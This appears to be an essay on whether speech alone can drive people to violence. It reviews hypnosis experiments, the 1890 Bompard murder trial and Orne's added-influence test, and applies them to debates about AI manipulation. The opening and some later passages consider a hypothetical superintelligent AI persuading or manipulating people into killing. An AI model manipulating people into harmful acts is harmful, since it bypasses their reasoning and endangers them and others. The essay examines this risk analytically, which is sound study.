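# Can Words Alone Make People Commit Violence? Hypnosis Experiments, Court Cases and AI Manipulation

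## The question and the terms needed to test it

Hypnosis is a procedure in which a willing person follows someone else's suggestions about what to see, feel, remember and do. The word also refers to the responsive state that many hypnotists believe the procedure produces. In *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, the American psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) traced the fear that a hypnotist could make somebody commit a crime to 1784, when a French commission on "animal magnetism", the forerunner of hypnosis, concluded that the treatment was dangerous to morality. In the 1840s the Scottish surgeon James Braid investigated more thoroughly. He thought that his subjects kept the will to refuse and that hypnotic suggestion could not make them commit crimes. Doctors, psychologists and courts have argued about it ever since, and their argument is also about whether one person can get another to do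 serious harm just by talking.

The question now also bears on the risks of AI. In a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that an AI much more intelligent than people would be able to wipe them out, and that "it can do that just by talking to us". As a precedent, he cited the storming of the US Capitol, which he said Donald Trump brought about by talking to people, without going there. MIT Sloan reported him saying on another occasion that machines unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". His argument assumes that people will do the harm because a machine talked them into it, which is an assumption about people at least as much as about machines.

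The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could construct ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes him and is inclined to agree. A chess program far stronger than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and the post suggests that an AI that can only talk may be in a similar position. It then ranks degrees of persuasive power, from weaker than a decent salesman up to complete control of another person's body. One level near the top is called "hypnotic". The post's case against anyone reaching that level relies on the generally accepted view that human hypnosis cannot get subjects to harm themselves or others and works only on suggestible people in a receptive setting. Writers on AI thus already use the old hypnosis record as evidence, usually in a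 single sentence.

### Suggestion, persuasion and their neighbours

A *suggestion* is a statement or instruction meant to make someone feel, believe or do something without using argument. For example, a parent might kiss a child's scraped knee and say that the pain is flying away. Hypnosis is a procedure for giving someone a series of suggestions. A nervous dental patient might agree to lean back, listen to a voice and let his jaw go numb. If he responds well, he feels the drill less.

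A man who wants to borrow his sister's car can illustrate the other terms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines *persuasion* as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. If the man shows his sister the repair bill for his own car and the letter with his hospital appointment, he is using rational persuasion, the benign sort, because she can check his reasons and reject them if they are weak. If he waits until she feels guilty about missing his birthday and then sighs about how alone he is, that is *manipulation*, which works by bypassing or impairing her reasoning. If he tells her he has insurance when he has none, that is *deception*, which means deliberately causing a false belief, and the paper counts it as a special case of manipulation. If he threatens to tell her employer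 about an old conviction unless she hands over the keys, that is *coercion*, which removes choices she used to have, though her reasoning may be unimpaired when she gives in.

Writers define manipulation slightly differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment. It describes manipulation as often covert, and in its most dangerous forms the target does not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. Concealment is common, but manipulation can happen without it. The sister may see exactly what the sigh is for and hand over the keys anyway. Hypnotists also mostly work in the open, with subjects who know who is giving the suggestions and have agreed to receive them.

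In the hypnosis literature, an *antisocial act* is one that is criminal, dangerous, or harmful to the actor or to others. *Verbal coercion* means using words alone, without force or captivity, to get someone to do what they would otherwise refuse to do. Whether this is possible is in dispute. The term is easy to confuse with ordinary coercion, where the words matter because of what the speaker can do if the person refuses.

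Finally, a *threat model* is a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and under what conditions. A householder who writes "a burglar could climb in at the back on weekdays, because the latch is broken and nobody is home before five" has made a threat model, and other people can check whether the latch is broken. Hinton's remark is the beginning of a threat model, but it doesn't explain how the talking would get people to act.

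### Two positions that survive any result

Around 1940, two American researchers held opposite views on whether hypnosis could make someone commit a crime. W. R. Wells maintained that a subject must carry out whatever the hypnotist suggests, and he attributed any refusal to insufficiently deep hypnosis or the wrong technique. Milton Erickson maintained that hypnosis could not compel a crime, and that a subject who committed one already wished to and had been given the opportunity by the situation. In *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, Orne (1972) compared the two views and observed that no evidence could refute either.

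Wells and Erickson can each explain any result, because each fills in the deciding fact only after seeing what the subject did. For Wells that fact is how deep the trance was, and for Erickson it is what the subject secretly wanted. Suppose a hypnotist orders a subject to steal a wallet. If the subject steals it, Wells takes this as proof, while Erickson replies that the man was already inclined to steal. If the subject refuses, Erickson takes that as proof, and Wells asks for a deeper trance. A single experiment might have counted against Wells if he had committed beforehand to a measure of depth, or against Erickson if he had committed to a list of the subject's wishes.

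Erickson's side of the dispute had long relied on a claim that was hard to test. In 1887 the French neurologist Georges Gilles de la Tourette wrote that a person in deep hypnosis will do nothing against his basic moral sentiments. Later writers influenced by psychoanalysis replaced "moral sentiments" with "unconscious wishes", but Orne noted that this made the claim no easier to test.

The debate over persuasive AI has the same two positions. People who believe that a sufficiently intelligent system would find the right words can explain any failure by saying that the system was not yet intelligent enough. *Levels of superpersuasion* considers a version of this argument, that a superintelligence would have tricks people cannot comprehend, and replies that this may well be true but is not self-evident. When a killing follows months of conversation with a chatbot, people who believe that words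 cannot make people commit violence can say that the killer was going to do it anyway. Either explanation could be correct in a particular case, but neither is a finding without an independent way to check it.

### The added-influence test

Orne proposed asking instead whether a hypnotist can get a person to do something under hypnosis that he could not get the same person to do without it, within the same relationship. This is the added-influence test. It also works for other influences, such as a lover's letters or a chatbot's messages, where the question is what the person would have done in the same circumstances without them.

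The test avoids the argument about secret wishes. If nobody can talk a student into stealing while he is awake, but he steals under hypnosis, then hypnosis added something, however much he had longed to steal. The test also excludes tricks that would have worked anyway. A hypnotist who poses as a faith healer and takes a patient's money has committed fraud, but the patient would have fallen for it awake. Orne used the word "control" for what hypnosis might increase, and defined it by the range of things one person can get another to do, how hard the other will try when obstacles come up, and how long the effect lasts.

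The test is hard to pass because people underestimate how much control exists to begin with. When Orne lectured to university students, he liked to ask one to take off his jacket, another to swap neckties with a neighbour and a third to remove his shoes. No student ever refused. He pointed out that if they had been under hypnosis, the audience would have marvelled at the hypnotist's power. He also describes a small experiment in which the experimenter asked casual acquaintances for a favour and, once they had agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They commonly answered "Why?", while people he knew equally little who had agreed to take part in an experiment commonly answered "Where?"

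The push-ups show control that comes from a role. In a *role relationship*, such as doctor and patient or experimenter and subject, both sides know what kinds of requests to expect, and almost anyone could fill either role. A *personal relationship* depends on the history and character of the two people in it. The two can conflict, as when a doctor treating a friend has to ask questions that would be improper between friends. Hypnosis usually takes place in a consulting room, in a laboratory or on a stage, where people's roles make odd requests acceptable. Television game shows of the period got volunteers to make fools of themselves without hypnosis. In the laboratory, Orne and his colleagues tried to invent a task that subjects would find meaningless. They failed, even when they had subjects repeatedly destroy their own work, because the subjects assumed the task had a purpose.

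Some famous demonstrations of hypnotic power are feats that people can perform without hypnosis. In one stage act, a hypnotized subject lies rigid with his shoulders on one chair and his heels on another while someone stands on his stomach. Orne was impressed until he tried it with people who were not hypnotized, who could do it easily.

Hypnosis can even lower compliance. In an old case, a hypnotized patient refused to uncover her chest for her physician, although she had let him examine her many times when awake. In a session Orne describes, a hypnotized woman would not make a fist, but made one without hesitation afterwards. Her family had often punished her for fist fighting when she was a child. These are anecdotes, but the refusals surprised the hypnotists, so it is less likely that the subjects were doing what someone expected of them.

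The test is hard to apply in court because it requires a comparison, and a court usually cannot observe what the defendant would have done without meeting the hypnotist. The experiments also differ from the best-documented criminal cases. Nearly all of them tested role relationships between near-strangers, whereas in those cases the hypnotist and the subject had a long and intense personal tie. Orne suggested that the right comparison in such cases is the control that extremely close friends have over one another.

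### Four ways control could rise

If hypnosis does add control, it must do so somehow, and Orne separated four possibilities that earlier writers had run together.

The first is weakened judgement. A subject who accepts that he is swimming in the sea, and tastes the salt, has stopped checking whether what he senses is real. He might also stop checking what his actions mean.

A falsified picture of reality is a narrower idea. The subject can still reason, but from false beliefs. For example, he believes that the gun in his hand is a cigarette lighter and acts sensibly for a man holding a lighter. Several researchers thought this kind of deception was the only way to make a hypnotic subject commit a crime. Ten years later Orne doubted that subjects were very deeply deceived, since a subject who "cannot see" a chair will still walk around it.

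In direct compulsion, the version found in novels, the subject knows what he is doing and does not want to do it, but does it anyway. In 1962 Orne found no definitive evidence that this happens. He also warned against relying on subjects' own reports, because people can feel completely controlled and still be able to stop as soon as they meet a request they dislike.

In the last route, the hypnotist and the subject both believe that the subject cannot resist. The subject therefore feels blameless and may agree to things that guilt would otherwise prevent. Orne compared this to how armies get their members to carry out destruction without much guilt, and he attributed the effect to the social situation rather than to a hypnotic state.

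Of the four, only direct compulsion requires anything mysterious. A patient liar can give someone a false picture of the world over months without any trance, and two people can convince each other that one of them has no choice. Orne reasonably set ordinary deception aside because his question was about hypnosis, but it has to be included when the question is whether words alone can make people commit violence.

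### Three classes of act

How much an influence has to add depends on the act. Orne blamed much of the confusion in the literature on a failure to distinguish three classes:

1. *Acts that the setting makes legitimate.* They would repel the person elsewhere, but the laboratory, clinic or stage makes them acceptable.
2. *Acts the person half wants.* He would not normally do them, but he has strong wishes, conscious or not, in their favour.
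3. *Acts the person does not want at all.* He has no wish to do them at any level, and would refuse anyone who asked within the existing relationship.

A setting can make some acts legitimate, such as taking a dollar from a stranger's wallet because a professor running a study says to. The student assumes that the professor will see the money returned. Orne predicted that the experiment alone, without hypnosis, would be enough to get people to do such things, and he later found a way to check this using people who faked hypnosis. But in the 1972 paper he allowed that an unscrupulous person could use a sham experiment to get people to do real damage, which he classed as trickery.

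His best example of a half-wanted act comes from a boys' camp. A counsellor who practised hypnosis suggested to a kitchen worker that he interrupt the camp director's Sunday service and announce that the director's moustache looked atrocious and must go. The man did it confidently. He had probably wanted to for some time, and hypnosis gave him an excuse. Cheating in an exam, or stealing from someone the thief hates, can work the same way when desire and guilt are nearly balanced and a small push is enough.

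Small pushes are hard to measure. An investigator would need to know the balance of a person's motives beforehand, and Orne thought interviews were too unreliable for that because psychiatrists are poor at predicting what even patients they know well will do. Asking the person first without hypnosis and then with it spoils the comparison. Someone asked to smash a vase may at first think it is priceless, but by the third request it is obvious that the experimenter is not worried about it.

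An influence can pass the added-influence test without amounting to compulsion, because the person may still be able to refuse. In 1972 Orne compared hypnosis to having a drink or two, where the excuse "I am drunk" often contributes more to bad behaviour than the alcohol does. He also compared it to pressure from friends, which he thought was the stronger influence. He observed that most vandalism would not happen without the group, yet it is hard to imagine a court acquitting a defendant because he was in one.

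Showing that influence can make people do things they do not want to do at all would take stronger evidence. Nearly all comparable people would have to refuse without the influence, and the situation could not look like an experiment. Orne thought the hypnotist would also need something obvious to gain, because a subject who sees no motive except curiosity will assume that somebody has made the act safe. Such unwanted acts matter most to a threat model in which a machine talks ordinary, unwilling people into killing. A threat model in which a machine talks to millions and pushes the few who are already close to violence into acting requires only that it can influence people to do what they half want to do.

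## Staged crimes in 1880s France and the trial of Gabrielle Bompard

In the 1880s two groups of French doctors disagreed about whether a hypnotist could turn an innocent person into a murderer, because they disagreed about what hypnosis was. At the Salpêtrière, a large Paris hospital, the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot had been hypnotising patients since about 1878. His patients suffered from hysteria, then the diagnosis for fits, numbness and paralysis without visible injury, and he came to see hypnosis as an artificial nervous illness that only hysterics could develop. In Nancy, in eastern France, the local doctor Ambroise Liébeault and the professor of medicine Hippolyte Bernheim thought almost anybody could enter hypnosis. They considered it a normal state in which people accept suggestions more readily than usual.

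The British doctor J. Milne Bramwell, who visited both Liébeault and Bernheim, quotes their early statements about how readily hypnotised people obey suggestions in *Hypnotism*, a textbook first published in 1903. Liébeault wrote that a subject in hypnotic sleep "carries out suggestions with the fatality of a falling stone". Bernheim called the deeply hypnotised subject "a perfect automaton". Their colleague Jules Liégeois, a law professor, concluded that a criminal could use such a person to sign false wills or poison a family. He also advised people who talk in their sleep not to look too long at strangers when alone with them in a railway compartment.

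Charcot's pupil Georges Gilles de la Tourette replied that hypnotised people keep their own personality and can resist. Paul Brouardel, the leading forensic doctor in Paris, thought that they accept suggestions they find pleasant or indifferent, if they trust the person giving them, and resist all others almost invincibly. He gave the example of a woman who was supposedly under her hypnotist's complete control but refused to empty an ink bottle over her best dress. The Salpêtrière doctors connected only one crime with hypnosis, the rape of a hypnotised person, and denied that hypnosis could make that person commit a crime.

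The Nancy doctors had far more experience than their rivals at the Salpêtrière, and drew their conclusions from thousands of people. Bramwell reports that they liked to quote an admission from the Salpêtrière side that it had seen only a dozen cases of true hypnosis in ten years and had used one long-term patient for a large share of its experiments. But none of Nancy's thousands of subjects had committed a crime, so Nancy, like the Salpêtrière, relied on staged crimes.

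### Mock murders

In June 1884 Gilles de la Tourette hypnotised Blanche Wittman, the best known of Charcot's hysterical patients, in front of colleagues and guests, including the playwright Jules Claretie. Bogousslavsky and Walusinski (2010), in *Gilles de la Tourette's criminal women*, translate his account of the scene. He told her that when she woke she would poison a Mr G. She objected that G. was a nice man who had done nothing to her, and that she was not a criminal. He then told her that G. was to blame for her quarrel with a Mrs R. She gave in, but said she had no poison and offered to use a knife or a gun. He poured her a glass of beer, said it was poisoned, and ordered her to forget who had given the instruction.

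Once awake, Wittman chatted with Claretie, complained of the heat and urged G. to drink the beer, which he would do only in exchange for a kiss. She drew back, then let him kiss her. To show that the beer was safe, she put the glass to her own lips, taking care not to swallow any. G. drank and fell to the floor. When a man playing the investigator questioned her, she denied there had been any poison and claimed as proof that she had drunk from the same glass.

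A woman under an irresistible command might behave this way, but so might a patient who knew that her doctors would not let her kill a colleague in front of a playwright. The bare order to poison G. had also failed, and she gave in only after the hypnotist gave her a grievance. Another patient, H. E., already had one. She had been complaining about how a junior doctor treated her, and when Gilles de la Tourette hypnotized her and suggested that she shoot the doctor, she did so with a fake gun, explaining afterwards that his treatment was poor.

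Bogousslavsky and Walusinski find these demonstrations hard to reconcile with the Salpêtrière's position. Gilles de la Tourette criticised Liégeois for staging crimes with harmless weapons, then staged two such crimes himself. He defended himself by arguing that these scenes could succeed only in a laboratory, where somebody had arranged the story beforehand. If a hypnotist forced a criminal suggestion on someone outside a laboratory, he expected the subject to collapse in a hysterical fit when it was time to act.

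A better argument for his side came from an unplanned incident that the psychologist Pierre Janet reported in 1889 and Orne retells. In front of an audience of judges and magistrates at the Salpêtrière, a deeply hypnotised woman stabbed with rubber daggers, poisoned with powdered sugar and carried out any other mock crime the hypnotist asked for. After the visitors left, the students who stayed to wake her wanted to end on a lighter note. They suggested that she was alone and would now undress, and she woke up at once.

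Orne infers that the patient could, at some level, tell a pretended crime from a situation that really would embarrass her. A rubber dagger could hurt nobody, but undressing would have exposed her to a group of students. His inference seems right, and it means her staged murders are not evidence that she would have committed a real one. The case does not establish that hypnotised people refuse real crimes, since nobody asked her to commit one. She was only one patient, and the students' request differed from the earlier ones in other ways, because the magistrates had left and the show was over. Modesty is also a poor guide to violence, since plenty of people who would never undress in front of strangers have hurt someone.

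Other hypnotists saw the same contrast, so it was probably not a quirk of one patient. Bernheim told a woman that she would feel nothing he did to her, and she did not react when he pushed a pin deep into her nose. But she blushed, resisted and woke when he tried to disarrange her clothes. A doctor named de Jong had a subject who accepted criminal suggestions as readily as innocent ones but would not undress in front of another person or reveal a trivial secret she had promised to keep. He thought she recognised that the crimes were harmless laboratory experiments, whereas undressing or revealing the secret would be real.

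The Belgian scholar Joseph Delboeuf, whom Orne describes as the Nancy school's lone dissenter, found a way to make a staged crime more realistic. A young woman known as J. sometimes looked after his country house, and she kept a revolver there because of riots in the area. One night a man tried to force the door. She took the gun, went into the hall and waited to shoot him, but he ran off. Some time later Delboeuf secretly unloaded the revolver, hypnotised her, told her that two people in the next room were robbers and ordered her to fire. She fetched the gun but refused to fire, however often he repeated the order. She stepped back and put the revolver carefully on the floor.

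J. had been ready to shoot a real burglar when she was awake, so she had no general objection to firing at robbers. As far as she knew, the gun was loaded. Most likely, she did not believe these robbers were real, or was not sure enough to risk killing two people. This counts against the idea that a hypnotist can get someone to commit a crime simply by describing a false situation, though it is again a test of one person, by a man who already doubted the automaton theory.

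### Asking the subjects

Bernheim and Liégeois assumed that a girl who dropped "arsenic" into her mother's tea believed it was arsenic, while Delboeuf assumed she knew it was sugar. Bramwell complained that none of them had thought to ask her under hypnosis, and admitted that for years he had neglected to ask his own subjects.

When Bramwell did start asking, he learned why a subject he calls Miss D had ignored his suggestion to steal a watch belonging to a Mr Barkworth, who was hiding behind a screen. Under hypnosis, she later explained that she had recognised the experiment and knew he would not ask her to do anything really wrong, but she did not want to do wrong "even in jest". She would, however, put a lump of sugar in her mother's tea even if he called it arsenic, because she would only be putting sugar in tea and he would be the one pretending to commit a crime.

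Bramwell also criticised Bernheim's examples of real acts. Bernheim had cited, as evidence of obedience, a young woman who stayed calm when he uncovered her in front of his assistants. But on his first visit to Bernheim's wards, Bramwell had seen him strip a patient who was not hypnotised, and neither she nor anyone else seemed to think it important. Bramwell was applying the added-influence test some sixty years before Orne stated it. He argued that the case would count only if Bernheim showed that the young woman would have objected when awake, without the influence of the hospital, her illness and the doctor's authority.

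Even Camille, Liébeault's model of automatic obedience, did not always obey him. In 1889 he introduced her to Bramwell and, on a warm summer's day, suggested that she would open the door, find a snowstorm and come back to warm herself at the unlit stove. She refused. He insisted for a while, then gave up and asked whether she would do it another time. She said, "Yes, to-morrow," and did it the next day.

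Liébeault eventually conceded that he could suggest a crime with absolute certainty to only 4 or 5 per cent of his subjects. Bramwell answered that nobody should define hypnosis by something that 95 per cent of hypnotised people do not show. His point about the definition is fair, but the danger remains, because one obedient subject in twenty would be enough for a criminal. The figure itself is weak because the Nancy school had only staged crimes to base it on.

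Bramwell's evidence has gaps. He claimed that hypnotised people always refuse what offends their moral sense, which is far more than a single practice could show, and one of his subjects, a devout shopkeeper, did hand a friend a cup of "poisoned" tea. Bramwell supposed that the man knew it was a game but never asked him. He also began telling new patients that no hypnotist could dominate them, and suggested under hypnosis that they would always be able to resist, so their confidence that they could refuse may partly have come from him. The refusals from his first years are more convincing, because he then believed that subjects were at his mercy and did his best to make them obedient.

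### A real corpse

The Salpêtrière doctors challenged Liégeois to show them one genuine crime. According to Gilles de la Tourette's 1891 pamphlet *L'Épilogue d'un procès célèbre*, Liégeois replied by asking whether he really had to bring them an actual corpse, which everybody knew he could not do. The strongest case he could offer a congress on hypnotism in Paris in August 1889 was that of Annette G., who had stolen a three-franc blanket. Her lawyer said she had acted under suggestion. Charcot's department kept her under observation and found that nobody could hypnotise her.

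That same month, the body of Gouffé, a bailiff who had disappeared from Paris on 26 July, turned up at Millery, near Lyon. Michel Eyraud, an adventurer who had run out of money, had used his much younger mistress, Gabrielle Bompard, to lure Gouffé to a flat so they could rob him. Bogousslavsky and Walusinski recount that she playfully put a cord round Gouffé's neck while Eyraud hid behind the couch, and that Eyraud then hanged him with it. The pair found no money on him or in his office. They took the body towards Lyon in a trunk bought in London, dumped it and fled to America.

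In January 1890 Bompard came back and gave herself up. She described the killing with complete indifference, more like a startled witness than an accomplice. The examining magistrate asked Brouardel and two other doctors, Auguste Motet and Gilbert Ballet, to assess her mind. They reported that her moral sense had stopped developing but her intelligence had not. They found no sign that anybody had coerced her, and concluded that she was sane, knew right from wrong and was responsible for what she had done.

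Hypnosis came into the case only after the doctors had finished examining Bompard. Brouardel later testified that the next day they read Bernheim's opinion of her in a hypnotism journal. Bernheim, who had never met her, wrote that she was highly suggestible and certainly hypnotisable, but that hypnotic sleep was not necessary. In his view, she had given herself body and soul to Eyraud, who exploited her and perhaps beat her, and she had followed his suggestions as far as luring his victim and helping to tie up the corpse. Apart from the word "suggestion", this describes a young woman controlled by a violent lover, and Bernheim had stretched his theory to cover it without any hypnosis.

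The three doctors examined Bompard again. They agreed that she could be hypnotised but found no sign that she had obeyed a suggestion in committing the crime. They noted that it had been prepared over a long time and that she had acted on her own initiative several times. She had also repeatedly told the investigators that Eyraud had never managed to hypnotise her.

### Liégeois against Brouardel

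The trial opened in Paris on 16 December 1890. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that the judge had received about 5,000 applications for eighty seats, and accused him of bullying the prisoners and dwelling on every sensational detail. Bernheim had broken his leg, so Liégeois came to testify for the defence in his place. Gilles de la Tourette was in the courtroom, and his account quotes the exchanges from the legal newspaper *Gazette des Tribunaux*. He openly sides with his two masters, Charcot and Brouardel, and begins by saying how pleased he is to announce their triumph.

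Liégeois told the court about his laboratory crimes, then argued that people in a "second state" can carry out criminal suggestions, whether they receive them under hypnosis or awake. He said Eyraud had put Bompard into this state, which was why she could not remember being hypnotised, and that she was not responsible for the crime because she had committed it in that state. His theory made her repeated statement that Eyraud had never hypnotised her a symptom of hypnosis, so it is hard to see what she could have said that would have counted against him.

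The Nancy school had compared the hypnotized subject to a falling stone, and Brouardel used the comparison against it. If a person in this state is an automaton, he said, she goes straight to her goal with no initiative of her own, and he knew of only very simple acts carried out under suggestion. Bompard had rented a flat, haggled over the terms, paid a deposit, travelled to London and back, gone to London again and returned with Eyraud to rent the rooms where they killed Gouffé. Brouardel asked whether she had been in a second state for all those weeks. He also asked why she recalled the murder so exactly if Eyraud had ordered her to forget, since Eyraud would first have made her forget his own part in it.

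The point about memory is hard to answer. The point about simple acts is weaker than Brouardel made it sound, because at his own side's demonstration Wittman had made small talk, flirted and faked a sip of beer. Still, a few minutes of improvisation in front of an audience is much simpler than a month of leases and Channel crossings.

His most useful evidence concerned a Dr Sacreste, who really had hypnotised Bompard before she knew Eyraud's plans and had suggested that she behave herself, without success. Sacreste told the court that his influence had been competing with that of a merchant from Lille who was leading her astray. Brouardel replied that she had naturally followed the suggestion she liked better, and that he had never claimed anything else. This gave the court something like a test of hypnosis in her case, and it had very little effect when it went against her wishes.

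Brouardel accepted that when two people live together, one has a certain influence over the other, but he did not accept that any such influence from Eyraud made Bompard innocent. He mocked Bernheim for explaining another murder case by saying that the wife had acted first under her lover's suggestion and then under her husband's. Either defendant could easily claim to have been influenced by the other, and Eyraud's lawyer told the jury that his client was the puppet and Bompard the evil influence.

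By his closing speech, Bompard's lawyer had largely dropped the claim that she had acted as an automaton. He now said that she had wanted to carry out the order she had received and had stepped forward with the cord, but could not go through with it. In his account, she had a nervous attack, and Eyraud threw himself on Gouffé and strangled him. The suggestion had failed in this version, but Gilles de la Tourette was delighted, because doctors at the Salpêtrière predicted a hysterical fit at the decisive moment.

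### What the jury decided

The court sentenced Eyraud to death and Bompard to twenty years' hard labour. By convicting her, the jury rejected the claim that she was not responsible for her acts. It did not have to decide whether hypnosis can ever produce a crime, or whether Eyraud had ever hypnotised her. The verdict also does not show how much his influence over her contributed, because a person can be heavily influenced and still be guilty.

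The prosecutor himself had asked the jury to consider Bompard's age, poor education and way of life, which could explain her lighter sentence without any hypnosis. The sentence has still misled people into thinking that the jury half believed in the hypnosis. *The Eyraud-Bompard Trial*, a London correspondent's report written on Boxing Day, attributed her lighter sentence to the fashion for hypnotism. The Spectator welcomed the prosecution's refusal to concede anything to the hypnotic plea, because a concession could have set a precedent even if Bompard lost. Edgar Bérillon, writing in the same hypnotism journal that had published Bernheim's opinion, said that people were divided over whether Liégeois had helped her at all. He thought the Nancy school had lost a legal battle it had no need to fight, and should wait for a crime that was plainly the result of suggestion.

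The medical witnesses were not neutral either. In *Murder under hypnosis* (1985), the historian Ruth Harris treats the killing as fairly banal and the trial as a contest between rival schools of psychiatry that also involved arguments about women's sexuality, the family, crowds and political radicalism. Elsewhere Harris notes that the Paris doctors worked for Bompard's conviction as vehemently as the prosecution did. Their partisanship is a good reason to distrust their tone and their portrait of her character, but it matters less for the rented flat and the trips to London, which do not depend on a theory of hysteria.

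Charcot's side had won, but Gilles de la Tourette told a newspaper in 1893 that after the trial Charcot had declared hypnotism finished for ten years. In December of that year a former patient, Rose Kamper, came to Gilles de la Tourette's home and shot him in the head, but he survived. She said that she had been hypnotised from a distance and that another person inside her had pushed her to shoot. A colleague of his quickly published a piece to stop rumours of a hypnotic crime. The doctors who examined Kamper found what psychiatrists would now call paranoid schizophrenia, according to Bogousslavsky and Walusinski, so there was still no unmistakable case of the kind Bérillon had described.

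Bernheim came to agree with his opponents on most points. Bramwell reports that at a congress in Moscow in 1897, Bernheim accepted that many subjects resist, that they carry out only suggestions they find agreeable or indifferent, and that some of them realise the crimes are experiments. He still maintained that a small proportion of people could be induced to commit real crimes. Experiments with sugar and rubber daggers could not settle whether he was right, and from 1939 American experimenters tried to create more convincing tests with rattlesnakes and acid.

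## The rattlesnake and acid experiments, 1939 to 1965

In 1939 the American psychologist L. W. Rowland published an experiment with a large, active diamondback rattlesnake. He put it in a box with a window and asked two deeply hypnotised people to pick it up, telling them it was a coil of rope. One reached for it immediately, but invisible glass blocked the way. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Rowland then asked two more hypnotised people to pick up the snake, without telling them it was rope, and both tried to grab it. He also told two hypnotised subjects that a liquid was concentrated sulphuric acid and very dangerous, and both threw it in an assistant's face when he asked them to.

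For comparison, Rowland asked 42 people of all ages, none of them hypnotised, to come to the laboratory and pick up the snake. Forty-one were badly frightened and would not go near the box, whereas three out of four hypnotised people had reached for the snake. This difference looks like a clear pass on the added-influence test.

P. C. Young repeated the experiment with eight deeply hypnotised subjects and published the results in 1952. Seven of them would handle snakes and throw nitric acid under hypnosis, but they recoiled from the same acts when awake. Comparing the same people in both states removes the worry that Rowland's hypnotised subjects happened to be braver than his 42 visitors.

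Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, point out a flaw in both comparisons. Rowland and Young pressed their hypnotised subjects hard to carry out the acts but did not press the waking subjects in the same way, so the difference in behaviour could have come from the hypnosis or from the pressure.

### Thefts, secrets and an attack on an officer

Other experimenters of the period asked for much less, telling hypnotised subjects to take a dollar bill, pick up someone else's wallet or tear up notes that looked important. Orne thought the results depended more on who was running the experiment than on the task.

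Wells believed that a properly hypnotised subject must obey, and he got subjects to steal. *Hypnosis in Interrogation*, a paper by Deshere that the CIA later released, describes one subject who came out of hypnosis, took a dollar from the hypnotist's coat as instructed, and then vehemently denied stealing anything. Wells argued that one success proved hypnosis could make people commit crimes, however many other experimenters failed. His argument is sound if the success really was a theft, but the hypnotist owned the dollar and had arranged for the subject to take it.

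Erickson believed the opposite. *Hypnosis and Criminal Behavior* (Murray, 1965) explains that he thought hypnotised people try to be good subjects and do whatever they think the experimenter wants, so he set out to remove that motive. He refused to take responsibility for their actions and made it clear that he would not be displeased if they said no. Many said no, even to some requests that they later agreed to when awake. Erickson concluded that hypnotised people have "a full capacity and ability for self protection".

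His precaution was sensible, but it probably created the opposite bias, because telling people that they may refuse suggests that the experimenter expects them to. Orne thought that Erickson's subjects sensed that they were supposed to turn down his requests. This would also explain why they complied more readily when awake than under hypnosis, since a helpful subject would behave that way for someone trying to show that hypnotised people protect themselves.

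A third experimenter, Brenman, first defined a task as antisocial and then, under hypnosis, described an imaginary situation that made it acceptable. Her subjects complied. Wells got the same sort of behaviour by asking directly, so her result does not show that a hypnotist has to falsify reality to get a crime. Murray reports a 1954 study by Lyon in which college students committed antisocial acts much more readily when the hypnotist used persuasion that let them justify the acts than when he gave a command. Young, however, had tried both methods and found little difference.

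Experimenters disagreed even about whether hypnotized people could resist harmless suggestions. In the 1920s Young had his subjects choose one suggestion from a list and decide in advance to resist it, and they resisted it despite being in a deep trance. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and reported that none of his subjects could resist.

The most violent of these demonstrations took place in the wartime US Army. Watkins, an officer, told a hypnotised soldier that a superior officer was Japanese. The soldier attacked the man, and several people had to restrain him. Watkins also got a member of the Women's Army Corps to reveal secret information that she had told him she would not reveal. Another army doctor, Schneck, caused an offence by accident when he told a hypnotised soldier to report to him the next day and the soldier left his duties to do so.

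Deshere objects that Watkins and Schneck were themselves army officers, so the offences could do no serious damage, and the subjects must have known this at some level. The objection applies well to the woman who told a secret, because her own superior officer was in the room and evidently did not stop her. It also applies to Schneck's soldier, since the army expected soldiers to follow a medical officer's instructions.

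The attack is harder to dismiss, because a blow hurts whether or not the attacker is punished. Orne suggests that the soldier may have enjoyed having such a good excuse to attack an officer, and that the people ready to hold him back helped him give a convincing performance. If so, he half wanted to do it, like the kitchen worker who remarked on the camp director's moustache. But this is a guess about one soldier's feelings, the kind of guess Orne criticised Erickson for relying on. The main weakness of the case is that it has no comparison. Nobody can say what hypnosis added without knowing whether Watkins could have talked the same soldier, awake, into hitting the same officer with the same people standing by.

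### Demand characteristics

Orne explained these contradictions by arguing that subjects respond to much more than the words of a request. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues from which participants infer what an experiment is meant to show and so what they should do. These cues include campus rumours, how the researchers recruited people, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, if students take the same test twice with some treatment in between, any of them can tell that the result is supposed to change.

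Most participants also want the experiment to work. They often asked afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Orne did not think they were simply putting on an act, because they are unaware of much of what they are doing. When the experimenter's hopes are too obvious, students may lean the other way in an effort to be honest, so the most powerful cues convey the purpose without making it obvious.

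Orne had people add up rows of random digits, tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They kept going for several hours, and said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. The trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but the experimenters expected people to stop and so probably weren't encouraging them to continue.

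People's willingness to do boring tasks shows only that they assume the tasks have a purpose. For dangerous tasks, they also have to assume that somebody has made the act safe, and Orne explained why they would in his 1962 chapter on antisocial behaviour. He imagined an experimenter who hands a volunteer a capsule and asks him to swallow it for an experiment. Anyone who has signed up for a drug study will do it. If the experimenter instead says the capsule is poisonous and will kill him, then tells him to swallow it, the volunteer may take this as a joke or a test of his sanity. But if the experimenter makes it clear that he really wants the capsule swallowed, the volunteer has to reconsider the claim about poison. He can reason that no responsible investigator would poison a subject, so either the capsule is harmless or there is an antidote.

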